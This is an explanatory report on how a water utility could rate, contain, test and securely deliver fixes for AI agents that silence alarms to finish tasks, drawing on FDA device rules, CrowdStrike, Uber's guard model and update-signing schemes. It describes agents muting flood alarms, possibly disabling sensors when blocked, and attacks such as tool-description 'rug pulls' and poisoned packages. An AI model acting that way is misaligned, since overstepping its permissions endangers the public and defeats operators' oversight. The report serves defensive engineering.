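| High water level in a storm | A street floods and someone drowns | Catastrophic |

The engineers can now split the report in two. The risk from silencing filter reminders is controlled, so that fix can wait for the next regular window, but the risk from silencing the other three alarms is uncontrolled. A single rating for "silencing alarms" would either exaggerate the danger of a late filter change or understate the danger of a flood.

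The engineers may object that they don't know how often the behavior occurs. The FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or models, so it focuses on how easy an attack would be. This makes sense for attacks, because an attacker can choose the rare conditions under which one succeeds. But when an agent silences alarms by itself, no one is choosing those conditions. The utility can run the agent through simulated tasks and count how often it happens, though a behavior as rare as Qwen's upload attempt may appear only after hundreds of thousands of runs.

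Until those tests are complete, the worst-case method is safer. Even at one case in 100,000 actions, the agents would silence about 36 alarms a month. If one in 1,000 of those alarms coincided with a real emergency, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 3.5 percent in 30 days and 7 percent in 60.

These figures treat the cases as independent, which they may not be. The FDA recommends a separate analysis of events that could harm many patients at once, such as when all the bedside monitors on a network restart together and the staff can't watch every patient. A storm could similarly set off alarms at many of the utility's stations while hundreds of identical agents are trying to finish their tasks. The engineers should therefore rate the severity for all 40 stations together as well as for one.

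A compensating control can reduce the risk before the publisher has a fix. Unlike the device in the hospital example, which could work without its network, the agents need their connection to the alarm system. The utility can instead remove their permission to silence high-priority alarms. This fits the FDA's definition because the control is outside the agents and the utility can set it up on site.

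If the utility's rules allow technicians to change account settings between maintenance windows, ten technicians who each visit two stations a day can finish in two days. At the assumed rate, the agents would silence two or three alarms in that time, compared with about 108 if the utility waited 60 days for the publisher's fix and another 30 for a window. Once the new settings are in place and an engineer has checked them, the risk is controlled and the permanent fix can wait for the regular window.

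### Where warnings about agents can go

All of this depends on the warning reaching the utility, so the FDA makes membership in an information-sharing body one of its four conditions. The FDA counts a manufacturer as an active member only if it shares what it learns, including its notices to customers, and has a documented process for acting on warnings from others. The body must share information about medical devices and have written policies, including on privacy.

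Members of these bodies can also ask for legal protection for their information. Information that qualifies is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and can't be used by regulators or in civil lawsuits. This protection matters for agents too, because without it, a utility that admits its agents silenced flood alarms may be giving evidence to people who could sue it over flood damage.

AI has several partial equivalents. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases mainly from public reports, so they would help the utility only after someone had published the problem. In October 2024, MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, opened an AI incident-sharing scheme that gives participating organizations anonymized reports. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, agreed in 2025 to exchange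 information about vulnerabilities and threats, but a small operator would depend on a member to pass on warnings. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing center led by the Department of Homeland Security.

A water utility may get more use out of WaterISAC, the security information-sharing center for American water utilities. Its members run similar equipment and would understand at once why a silenced alarm matters. But a sector's center may not receive reports of a problem that first appears in a hospital or an office, so the agent's publisher should also report to an AI scheme. A useful report would name the model, the agent software and the tools involved, because operators can't otherwise tell whether the warning applies to their own agents.

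### Where agents differ from medical devices

The FDA's definitions could cover a model's behavior as well as flaws in code, since an exploit can be accidental as well as intentional. But a fix to behavior is harder to verify. A test can confirm that a manufacturer has closed a port, while tests of a model retrained to stop silencing alarms can show only that it silences them less often. The utility should therefore call the risk controlled only if a firm limit, such as the new account settings, prevents the behavior, or if tests show that the remaining rate is low enough to accept.

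The legal meaning of "update" also fits agents badly, because the FDA reads section 524B as requiring actions that modify a device's code. The best remedy for an agent is often a new line in a rule file, a revised policy for a guard model or a narrower permission, and these may not change any program code. A similar law for agents would need to cover rules, instructions, permissions and model weights explicitly. The required list of components should also name the model, any adapters and the guard model, so that operators can tell when a problem in one product is likely to affect another.

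Severity is harder for an agent's publisher to judge than for a device manufacturer. The maker of an insulin pump knows what the pump is for, but a publisher may not know whether a customer has connected its agent to a calendar or a water pump. An agent that mutes notifications to finish a task may cause an office worker to miss a meeting, while the same behavior in a pumping station could kill people. Medical devices raise a milder form of this problem. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's example of a thermometer that poses little security risk on its own but much more in a safety-critical control loop.

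For agents, it makes sense to divide the work between the publisher and the operators. The publisher can best judge how easily the behavior occurs and under what conditions, because it can test the agent and collect reports from many customers. Each operator then rates the severity for its own tools, since a problem the publisher considers minor may be serious for customers with the most dangerous equipment.

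The FDA's approach also leaves a gap on privacy, because it doesn't count the loss of confidential information as patient harm. In one FDA example, a misconfigured database lets an unauthorized person read patients' health information but not change it, and the manufacturer concludes that the risk is controlled. The 2026 advice keeps this general approach, though the FDA wants protection for data whose disclosure could lead to physical harm, such as passwords and cryptographic keys.

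This exclusion would be a serious mistake for personal agents. An agent that sends a client's file to a stranger may ruin a lawyer's practice without injuring anyone. Operators need a second severity scale for disclosure, based on how sensitive the information is and how many people it concerns. They should also consider that nobody can reliably take back a leaked file, so a fix on day 60 only prevents further leaks.

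The FDA's procedure also relies on a manufacturer that is responsible for the whole device, including components from other companies. Many agents have no such manufacturer. One company may train the model, another write the agent software and a third supply the sandbox, while the operator grants the permissions. Each can plausibly argue that someone else is responsible for the silenced alarms. If the operator assembled the agent from open components, it may have to rate the report and write the fix itself.

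Responsibility for AI is disputed even in medicine. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that the makers are best able to evaluate them. This argument is convincing for faults in a model, which a hospital can rarely inspect, but less so for permissions the hospital itself has granted. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices and monitor them after sale.

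### Are 30 and 60 days still short enough?

The FDA chose its time limits in 2016, when finding and exploiting a weakness usually took skilled people a long time. AI has made part of that work faster and cheaper. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports on newly discovered flaws in connected devices, a category that includes equipment used in critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face spread through several of the company's clusters in one weekend. If attackers can work at that speed, a warning that arrives after 30 days may well be too late to prevent damage.

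Defenders have become faster too. Sangfor needs 16 to 24 hours to adapt its guard model to a new threat, so 60 days is generous for that kind of fix. But a publisher that hurries may release a rule that stops a pump, so the FDA's 2016 requirement that a fix not add more risk than it removes still makes sense. Testing may become the slowest step, especially where equipment differs between stations.

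The silenced alarms involve no attacker, so faster attackers matter less there than the number of actions the agents take before they are protected. If the agents take *A* actions a day, a share *r* of those actions causes the problem, and the operator can tolerate *N* cases, the operator has about *N*/(*A* × *r*) days to put a control in place. For the utility, *A* is 120,000. Suppose *r* is one in 100,000, one silenced alarm in ten is high-priority, and the utility will tolerate one high-priority case. Then *N* is about 10, and the utility has about eight days. If *r* is ten times lower, it has about 83 days and can wait for a regular window.

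The calculation gives an average, so the first case could still come on the first day. The deadline also depends heavily on a rate that the utility doesn't yet know. An operator that is unsure can set separate deadlines for the warning, the interim control and the fix, because a warning needs far less testing than a change to the agents. The utility might use the following limits.

| Finding | Example | Warning | Interim control | Tested fix |
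|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled, and attackers could exploit it | A supplier's message can make agents stop pumps | Same day | Within two days, such as blocking suppliers' messages | In an extra window, as soon as it passes its tests |
| Uncontrolled, without an attacker | Agents silence flood alarms | Within two days | Within a week | In the next regular window if the interim control works, otherwise in an extra one |
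| Controlled | Agents silence filter reminders | With the next update | None | In the next regular window |

A public warning about an attack can also help attackers who had not known of it. The publisher should therefore first tell its customers privately how to protect themselves, and withhold the details others would need to copy the attack until operators have had time to act. There is little reason to keep the silenced alarms secret, so the publisher can tell everyone about them at once.

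## Testing an update and releasing it in stages

The fix for silenced alarms may be a single line in a rule file, but that line can stop a pump or crash the program that reads it. Careful software companies therefore try a change on old records and then on a few machines before they install it everywhere. The utility can do the same with its alarm rule.

1. An engineer writes the rule and freezes its text.
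2. The engineer replays past incidents to see whether the rule would have stopped them.
3. A replay of ordinary work shows which legitimate actions the rule would block.
4. The rule runs silently beside the old rules. The software records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing.
5. A few agents enforce the rule.
6. More agents enforce it, until all of them do.
7. If the rule crosses limits that the utility set beforehand, the utility withdraws it.

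### How a small update crashed Windows computers in 2024

On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update was configuration data with patterns for recognizing new attack techniques, not program code. The sensor, CrowdStrike's program on each customer's computer, compares such patterns with activity on that computer, much as an agent's software compares actions with a rule file.

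The fault arose because CrowdStrike had defined 21 fields for this type of pattern, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. Tests missed the mismatch because the test patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one. The first patterns that customers received also had a wildcard there, but one of the two released on 19 July had a specific condition instead. When the sensor tried to read a 21st value, it read past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

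The program that checks patterns before release also assumed 21 values, so it approved the update. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, reposted by Publicnow (2024), the company had relied on a test from March, the checking program and the success of earlier patterns. Each new version of the sensor goes through long tests, including Microsoft's certification program, but those tests use the pattern files that exist at the time, so they could not cover a pattern that CrowdStrike wrote months later. The company also had no staged release for patterns. A trial on a few computers would very likely have exposed the fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity.

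By early August 2024, CrowdStrike had made the sensor check the length of its list and had begun testing every new pattern, not only the first of each type. New patterns now go to a small test group and then to successively larger groups of computers, with a waiting period after each step. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists these extra release stages as complete. Customers can also choose where and when to install new patterns.

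### Freezing the rule and checking that it fits

*Persona Guardrail* describes how Uber updates the guard on its customer-facing agents. Each agent has lists of permitted and forbidden requests and responses. When Uber puts the lists into service, the software copies them into a snapshot that later edits don't affect. To change a rule, staff clone the lists, edit the clone and send it through every stage as a new candidate. Customers therefore get the same version that passed the tests.

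The utility should be just as strict. The trial starts again if an engineer corrects the wording of the alarm rule halfway through, or if the utility replaces the agents' model or adds a tool. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act on the physical world, warns that evidence about one configuration may not hold after a material change.

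Before any trial, the engineer should check whether the rule fits the system around it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, propose four such checks for new versions of a robot's skills. The last column shows how they apply to the alarm rule.

| Check | Question | What could go wrong with the alarm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the existing software use the new version? | Some stations' software has another name for the request that silences an alarm, so the rule has no effect there |
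| Policy | Do the existing limits still cover everything the system can do? | An agent that can't silence an alarm raises its threshold instead |
| Behavior | Does the system retry, stall or break rules more often? | A refused agent repeats its request for hours and neglects other work |
| Recovery | Can the system detect a failure and return to the old version? | The station has deleted the old rules, or can't load them without outside help |

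CrowdStrike's miscount was an interface fault, and a simple comparison of the two numbers would have found it.

Qin and colleagues tested the checks on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They prepared 42 new versions of its skills, 24 of them deliberately faulty. The checks stopped 18 of the faulty versions and none of the harmless ones. The six that got through had only slight faults, such as a small rise in odd behavior. Real faults may be harder to catch, since the researchers designed most of the faults in this test to match the four checks.

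### Replaying incidents and ordinary work

A replay needs old records and a correct answer for each one. Uber tests every candidate version on three collections of cases. The first contains clear cases that no new version may get wrong, the second contains attacks and borderline cases, and the third is a sample of real traffic. The candidate must meet fixed limits for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on all three. Uber doesn't publish these limits, so other operators have to choose their own.

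A rule has to be tested on different examples from the ones that inspired it. Uber keeps the two sets separate, and it puts near-copies, related conversations and variants of one attack in the same set. If a single storm led the utility's agents to silence 30 alarms, all 30 cases belong in one set. Otherwise the test may show only that the rule works for the storm the engineer wrote it for.

Someone also has to decide which blocks are wrongful. At Uber, a stronger model judges each interaction without seeing the guard's verdict. People then review the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. Testers need to decide in advance whether it is wrongful to block a message that combines a legitimate request with a forbidden one, such as a technician's "replace the valve and mute the alarm". Uber's guard blocked 92 percent of such mixed messages in a benchmark. Its wrongful-block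 rate was 3.6 percent without them, but 17 percent if testers included them and counted each block as a mistake.

The replay should include ordinary work, because each new prohibition may block some of it. With a refined list of permitted requests and responses, Uber's guard wrongly blocked 36 of 1,004 legitimate messages and let through 47 of 996 that it should have blocked. When the engineers added a forbidden list, the guard let through 20, but wrongful blocks rose to 82. Wrongful blocks can also be more common for one kind of work than the average. Before the engineers added the forbidden list, the rate ranged from 0.8 percent for a travel agent to 6.4 percent for a banking agent. The utility should therefore count wrongful blocks separately for each type of station and task.

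Sites with modest hardware may be able to run only a small guard model, which can reject many legitimate requests. In a comparison of models, one with three billion parameters approved only 49 to 67 percent of legitimate requests, while the guard Uber chose approved 99 to 100 percent. Uber's guard has 30 billion parameters, of which about three billion are active at a time. Operators limited to a small guard may have to use it for only a few narrow questions.

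Uber reports that in live service its guard wrongly blocks less than 1 percent of messages and wrongly allows less than 2 percent. Those are good results for a chat service, but a 1 percent error rate would wrongly block 1,200 of the utility's 120,000 daily actions. Uber's guard also checks only the user's request and the agent's final response, not the tool actions in between, so an agent could silence an alarm without the guard detecting it. The utility needs a rule that checks the action itself, and its replay has to include records of actions as well as conversations.

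### Running the rule silently

In silent running, also called shadow mode, the software applies the new rule to live work and records the results, but still enforces only the old rules. Uber does this with a sample of its traffic and looks at where the results of the old and new versions differ. Some differences are intended, since the alarm rule should give a different result from the old rules whenever an agent silences an alarm to finish a task. An engineer therefore has to read each case to see which version was right.

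Silent running can reveal faults that isolated tests miss. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, isolated tests revealed 60 percent of the problems found before activation, and silent running the other 40 percent. One kind of problem, in which the robot kept retrying a movement, appeared only in silent running because it depended on the timing of live signals.

However, silent running can't show what an agent does after a refusal, because the utility isn't yet enforcing the new rule. An agent forbidden to silence an alarm might wait for a technician, or it might switch off the sensor that triggered the alarm. The utility will learn how its agents respond only when it enforces the rule, first in a simulation and then on a few real agents.

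Silent running also takes an extra month at a station without a connection, because a technician installs the rule in one monthly window and collects the results in the next. The utility can probably skip this step for the alarm rule. A plain rule that checks each action by itself gives the same result on a complete log as on live work, so an engineer can replay last month's logs in the office instead. Silent running is worth the extra month for a new guard model, because the model's result may depend on context that the logs don't contain.

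### How much a clean trial proves

A wrongful-block rate of 0.1 percent would stop about 120 of the utility's legitimate actions a day, or three at each station. A trial has to be large enough to detect rates this low.

Suppose 20 agents enforce the rule for two days, each taking 300 actions a day, and the rule wrongly blocks none of their 12,000 actions. If the true rate of wrongful blocks is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* actions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is very close to 3/*n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate, and for 12,000 actions it is 0.025 percent. The trial therefore makes 120 wrongful blocks a day very unlikely, but it does not rule out 30. The table gives the same bound for larger tests that also find no wrongful blocks.

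| Test | Actions | Upper bound on the rate | Wrongful blocks a day across all 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents enforce the rule for two days | 12,000 | 0.025% | 30 |
| 20 agents enforce the rule for 30 days | 180,000 | 0.0017% | 2 |
| All 400 agents run the rule silently for three days | 360,000 | 0.00083% | 1 |
| An engineer replays a month of logs from all 400 agents | 3.6 million | 0.000083% | 0.1 |

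The replay gives by far the tightest bound and puts no pump at risk. The trial on 20 agents is still necessary to see how they react to refusals, but it measures a low rate poorly.

These bounds assume that the actions are independent and that each has the same chance of a wrongful block, but neither assumption is safe. The actions may not be independent, because the agents are identical and those at one station share equipment and technicians. The chance of a wrongful block can also vary with the weather, and two dry days provide no evidence about a rule that blocks the backup pump in a storm.

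A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of actions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of actions in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. Suppose *r* is 0.01 for actions at the same station. If the 20 trial agents are split evenly between two stations, each group has 6,000 actions, and the 12,000 actions provide only as much information as about 200 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 30 wrongful blocks a day to about 1,800. With one trial agent at each of 20 stations, each group has 600 actions, the trial provides as much information as about 1,700 independent actions, and the upper bound is about 210 wrongful blocks a day.

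The utility should therefore spread its trial agents across as many stations as it can. This is also safer, because if the new rule stops the trial agent at a station from acting, the other nine agents there continue under the old rules.

Most of the 12,000 actions also have nothing to do with alarms. If one in 1,000 does, the trial tests the rule only 12 times, and a rule that wrongly blocks 22 percent of legitimate alarm-related actions could still produce a clean result. For example, the rule might block an agent from reading an alarm's history because the request is almost the same as the one for silencing it. The engineer can get more evidence by giving the trial agents simulated alarms to handle.

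### When to widen and when to withdraw

The utility should decide before the trial what would make it withdraw the rule, since people who have spent weeks on a rule may find reasons to excuse its mistakes. Suppose the utility can tolerate one wrongful block in 10,000 actions, or 12 a day across all the agents. At that rate, a trial of 12,000 actions would produce 1.2 wrongful blocks on average. If the utility withdraws the rule at the fourth wrongful block, a rule with the tolerable rate has about a 3 percent chance of being withdrawn, while a rule that wrongly blocks one action in 1,000 has only about a 0.2 percent chance of passing. These figures again assume that wrongful blocks are independent of each other. For the most dangerous mistakes, such as blocking the backup pump, one case should be enough to withdraw the rule.

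With one maintenance window a month, the utility could use the following schedule.

| Step | Agents enforcing the rule | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first window: replay and simulated storm | None | The rule stops every recorded case of improper silencing and no pump command |
| First window | 20, one at each of 20 stations | Fewer than four wrongful blocks in the first two days, and no agent finds a way around the rule |
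| Second window | All 400 | The utility keeps counting wrongful blocks, especially in the first storm |

A staged release protects the other 380 agents a month later than an immediate release would. Until then, the utility can rely on the account settings that stop agents from silencing high-priority alarms.

At Uber, if a candidate snapshot performs badly, staff stop the release and keep or restore the previous snapshot. Restoring an old version can fail. Qin and colleagues disturbed the simulated robot's sensors and motors after activating new versions, then tried to restore the old ones. They succeeded in about 80 percent of 240 attempts, and calculated that the rate would have been 58 percent if they had not checked beforehand that each new version allowed a return to the old one. The utility should practice withdrawing the rule on its 20 trial agents before it widens the release. Any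 version check that blocks a return to old rules must make an exception for deliberate restoration.

Withdrawing the alarm rule also brings back the original danger, so the account settings should stay in place until the new rule is known to work on all 400 agents. The software also should not simply halt the agents when something goes wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an immediate stop can itself be dangerous, for example when a robot is carrying a load. Stopping an agent that is managing pumps in a storm may be dangerous too.

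Caution has a price too. Qin and colleagues compared three strategies over six rounds of upgrades.

| Strategy | Tasks completed | Unsafe activations in the last round | Policy violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never upgrade | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every new version at once | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Check, test and release in stages | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

Staging prevented every unsafe activation, which is the strongest result in the paper. Immediate upgrades raised task completion by 7.4 percentage points and staged ones by only 1.9, about a quarter as much. Results varied so widely between runs that the true share is uncertain, but these figures don't support the paper's claim that staging preserved most of the benefit of upgrading. In a separate experiment with three sets of limits, the process caught every faulty version under all three, but it apparently also rejected 54 percent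 of the harmless ones under the loosest limits and 64 percent under the strictest. When the update is a safety rule, rejecting a good version leaves a known danger in place, so the strictest limits are not necessarily the safest.

### Hurried patches and slow faults

Two failures in November 2026 illustrate the risks of hurrying an update and the limits of releasing one slowly. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of outages at companies and US agencies. On 17 November, an internal network for classified information at the National Security Agency (NSA) went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed this to urgent patching after an alert about PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Some systems did not come back up afterward. The NSA mentioned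 only scheduled routine maintenance.

Microsoft traced its 11 November outage in part to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. A fault can therefore go unnoticed through months of use until another change, in this case a server upgrade, exposes it. Staged release would have caught CrowdStrike's error within minutes or hours, but it offers much less protection against faults like Microsoft's. An operator has to keep monitoring the update after the last stage and keep the old version ready.

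Some experts argue that there is no longer time for long trials. Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, used to let patches "bake in" while others discovered their faults, but in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) considers this too dangerous now. Attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days, and Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in one month. Grantham-Philips and colleagues add that, according to Google, attackers use AI to identify the flaw that a patch repairs. This is a particular problem for staged release, because an attacker who gets a copy from the first group learns how to attack everyone still waiting.

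Goldstein argues persuasively against waiting when attackers can reach a flaw, but he doesn't argue against testing. He still wants a person who understands the system to approve whatever goes into service. An engineer can replay a month of logs in hours, and a trial can last one day instead of thirty. The NSA's advice about PHP was to patch immediately or go offline, and the utility's stations already have no route to the internet. An isolated operator usually has time for a proper trial, provided that attackers have no other way in, such as a supplier's message.

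### Approving a kind of change in advance

An operator can save time without skipping tests by agreeing on the tests before it needs them. The FDA has a similar procedure for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new application for each significant one, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*.

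The FDA's current advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the law firm Knobbe notes is not legally binding. Other countries may follow, since RAPS reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that an international forum of device regulators has completed a document on how agencies can adopt such plans.

In *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, Vecchione summarizes the three parts of a plan: the planned changes; the methods for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The utility and its publisher could write a similar plan for rules.

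| Part of the plan | What the utility's plan could contain |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | New bans on using alarms or sending messages, written in the existing rule format; no new permissions and no bans that affect pumps |
| Methods | A replay of the latest month of logs, a simulated storm, a trial on 20 agents, and fixed limits for widening and withdrawal |
| Impact assessment | What a mistaken ban could do at each type of station, and how technicians would work around it |

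Such a plan suits rules because it can define a change by its form and its tests. A plan that covered any new ban on using the alarm system would have included the alarm rule, even though nobody had foreseen silenced alarms. For a medical device, the FDA's approval gives the plan its authority. Where no regulator has to approve an agent's rules, a contract between the publisher and the operator could provide that authority.

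The idea works less well for guard models. A plan can cover retraining a guard on new examples of a danger it already detects, since tests for that danger exist, but not properly cover a new category of danger, because someone first has to write the tests.

CrowdStrike's failure shows the risk of approving changes by type, because the company fully tested only the first pattern of a type and then trusted the later ones. Approval by type is safe only if every new rule goes through the tests and the tests try a specific value in every field that a rule can use. The operator can then agree to the type of change once and, for each new rule, need only the test results and proof that the file at the station is the one that passed.

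## Signing and delivering an update that the agent can check

After its trial, the utility has a rule file that passed every test, and it needs all 400 agents to load exactly that file. The file travels to each station on a memory stick. The station's computer can't check with the office that the file is genuine, so it has to verify the file using only what is on the stick and what is already on its own disk.

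A rule bundle may be forged or altered, genuine but out of date, or genuine and current but still harmful because its writer made a mistake or meant to do damage. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, who devised the connectivity regimes, point out that a signature protects only against forgery and alteration. The agent needs version numbers and dates to tell whether a bundle is current, and it depends on the people who wrote and tested the rules to make sure the rules are sound.

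### Genuine updates that did harm

In 2020, attackers used signed updates to break into US government agencies and large companies. The attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, got into the system where SolarWinds assembled its network-monitoring program, Orion, and added a back door. SolarWinds signed the altered program as it signed every release, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The security company FireEye discovered the back door about nine months later. Anyone who checked the signature before then would have found it valid, because the file came from SolarWinds and nobody had changed it after signing.

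*Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case from 2025 that involved AI agents directly. The package postmark-mcp, which let agents send email, worked properly for fifteen releases. The next release added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an attacker, and it reached hundreds of organizations before it was removed. The release came from the package's usual publisher, so checking the publisher's identity would not have caught it.

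Lotfi and colleagues also describe the "rug pull", in which the server behind a trusted tool replaces the tool's harmless description with a malicious one. Many agents never recheck a description after accepting it. Because an agent reads these descriptions as guidance, changing a few words can redirect it without changing its program.

An operator who had approved postmark-mcp's fifteenth release by its hash would have stayed on that release until someone approved the next. Comparing the two releases would have shown the new line, although a hurried reviewer might still have missed its purpose. SolarWinds' customers, however, received a compiled program that few of them could have read. Rule sets are more like postmark-mcp because they are short and written as text.

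### How The Update Framework limits the damage

The Update Framework (TUF) is a public specification for update systems designed to stay safe even if someone steals some of the keys. API Evangelist, a website that catalogs technical standards, calls it the standard "most often reinvented badly". TUF divides the power to issue an update among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | What someone with only this role's keys could do |
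|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and the number of signatures each role needs | Replace the other keys and take over the whole system |
| Targets | The names, sizes and hashes of the update files | Prepare a malicious update, but not get it accepted without the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the lists that belong together | Little without the timestamp key |
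| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the newest | Hide new updates for a while by vouching for the old snapshot |

The publisher signs with the timestamp key so often that it usually has to keep the key on a connected computer, where a thief can reach it most easily. A thief who has only this key can do the least harm. The root keys would let a thief do the most harm, so a publisher can keep them offline with different people and require, for example, signatures from three out of five keys.

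The Update Framework's *Security* page lists the attacks this design has to withstand. In a rollback attack, someone presents an old update that is still correctly signed. If version 7 of the utility's rules lets agents silence alarms and version 8 forbids it, an attacker could restore that permission by delivering version 7 again. To prevent this, the agent remembers the highest version number it has accepted and refuses anything lower.

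Version numbers don't help if the attacker withholds version 8 from the agent. TUF defends against this "freeze attack" by giving every signed statement an expiry date. An agent that has received nothing newer by that date can tell that something is wrong. It can then raise an alarm, although it still can't obtain the missing update or even be sure that one exists.

The Update Framework (TUF) protects against a stolen key with separate roles, several required signatures and a quick way to replace keys. These measures also help against what TUF calls a fast-forward attack, in which someone with enough keys signs an update with an enormous version number, so the agent rejects every later, genuine update as old. To recover, the publisher replaces the affected keys, and the agents discard the version numbers signed with the old keys.

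The snapshot role prevents mismatched updates by showing the agent which file versions belong together. Suppose the utility's new rule set lets the guard model decide when an agent may mute a minor alarm, and a new guard policy explains how. If a station received the new rules with the old policy, both files would be genuine, but the guard would have no instructions about alarms.

The right expiry period depends on how often the agent can receive updates. An agent that is always online can use a timestamp that lasts one day. If a technician delivers updates every 30 days, a one-day timestamp would be out of date for 29 of them. A 45-day period allows for a visit two weeks late, but an attacker who starts intercepting memory sticks just after a visit could go unnoticed for up to 45 days. A 75-day period would allow for one missed visit, but the attacker could go unnoticed for a month longer.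 Deciding what the agent should do when its rules expire is a separate problem, and a difficult one where pumps can't stop.

### Microsoft's proposal for signed rule bundles

ADR 0029, the May 2026 proposal for rule bundles, addresses a weakness in Microsoft's own toolkit for governing agents. The toolkit loads any rule file in the correct format. Microsoft acknowledges that anyone who can write to the right folder, or intercept a download, can silently change the rules for every agent that uses them.

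Under the proposal, a bundle contains the rule files and a manifest, which lists the publisher, the bundle's name and version, its creation date and the hash of every file. The publisher signs only the manifest, but changing any file would change its hash, so the signature protects every file. The software checks the hashes before it interprets the rules, because two programs can read the same text file differently. It also rejects links that could make it write elsewhere on the machine, and archives that are larger than 10 megabytes or contain unlisted files.

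#### The trust root and derived permissions

The operator's trust root starts empty, so the software at first accepts no bundles, not even those from Microsoft's own project. For each publisher it adds, the operator records the fingerprints of the accepted keys, the lowest acceptable version and the kinds of rule the publisher may change. Recording a fingerprint is called pinning the key. A label would not be enough to identify a key, since anyone can give a key any label.

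The software identifies a bundle by both its publisher and its name, so a stranger can't pass off their own bundle as the one the operator wanted by giving it the same name.

The software checks the actual rules in a bundle rather than relying on the publisher's description. For example, if a publisher may supply only content filters, the software rejects its whole bundle if even one rule concerns network access. It also rejects a bundle containing a section it doesn't recognize, unless the operator has chosen otherwise for that publisher. This is safer than ignoring the section, but an older copy of the software may reject useful new kinds of rule.

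#### The lockfile

A bundle's address can lead to different files over time, because the server's owner can move a label such as "version 1.2.0" from one file to another. The software therefore looks up the exact file behind the label at installation and records its hash in a lockfile. The agent then loads only a bundle with that hash. The lockfile also covers all of the bundle's dependencies.

If the hash in the lockfile matches that of the bundle that passed the trial, each of the utility's 400 agents loads either the tested rules or nothing new. Microsoft also recommends repeating the check at regular intervals, which would reveal, for example, whether someone had edited a rule by hand on one machine.

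#### The public log

By default, the software also requires that the bundle appear in a public log. The log's owner can add entries, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. If a thief signs a bundle with a publisher's stolen key, the bundle has to appear in the log before agents will accept it, so the publisher can see an entry it didn't make. The log must also reject a second bundle with the same publisher, name and version but different contents. None of this stops a malicious bundle by itself, because somebody has to read the log.

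A station without a network can't consult the log, but it can check a proof that someone brings to it. The log hashes its entries, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which the log's owner signs. A proof consists of the neighboring hash at each level. The agent starts with its own bundle, recalculates the hashes up to the top, and compares the result with the signed hash. For a log with *n* entries, this takes about log₂ *n* steps. The sample lockfile in Microsoft's proposal refers to entry number 18,923,441, and a proof from a log of roughly that size needs at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

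The offline proof shows that the bundle was in the log when the proof was made, but it can't show whether the bundle has been revoked since. If a technician last visited a station three weeks ago, the station's revocation data is three weeks old.

#### Two ways to revoke a bundle

A publisher that discovers a bad bundle can add a signed revocation to the log, giving the reason as a stolen key, a compromised build, a mistake in the rules, or obsolescence. It must sign the revocation with a key that is still trusted or with a special recovery key, which it may need if its ordinary key has been stolen.

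The operator can also act alone by adding one line, the bundle's hash or the key's fingerprint, to a blocked list in its trust root. This works even if the publisher has gone out of business or denies that anything is wrong. At the utility, however, ten technicians need two days to add the line to 40 separate computers.

#### What the proposal leaves open

TUF can require several signatures for an update, but Microsoft's proposal requires only one, from any pinned key. When a publisher changes its key, the operator keeps the old one in its trust root for as long as bundles signed with it remain valid, so a thief who steals either key can sign an update. The lockfile and the limits on each publisher reduce what the thief can do, but they don't replace a second signature.

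The proposal also protects poorly against withheld updates. Its main safeguard is the 365-day limit on a bundle's age, so a station could miss an urgent rule for most of a year before the limit exposed the problem. Lowering the limit to 45 days would force the publisher to keep reissuing unchanged bundles. TUF's separate timestamp is better because the publisher can renew a short statement without reissuing the rules.

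The trust root is an ordinary file, and an attacker who can edit it can add a publisher. Microsoft leaves its protection to the operator's existing systems and lists a signed trust root as future work. In the meantime, it suggests that the operator's build system sign a record of the trust root and lockfile, which agents could check at startup.

### What exists today

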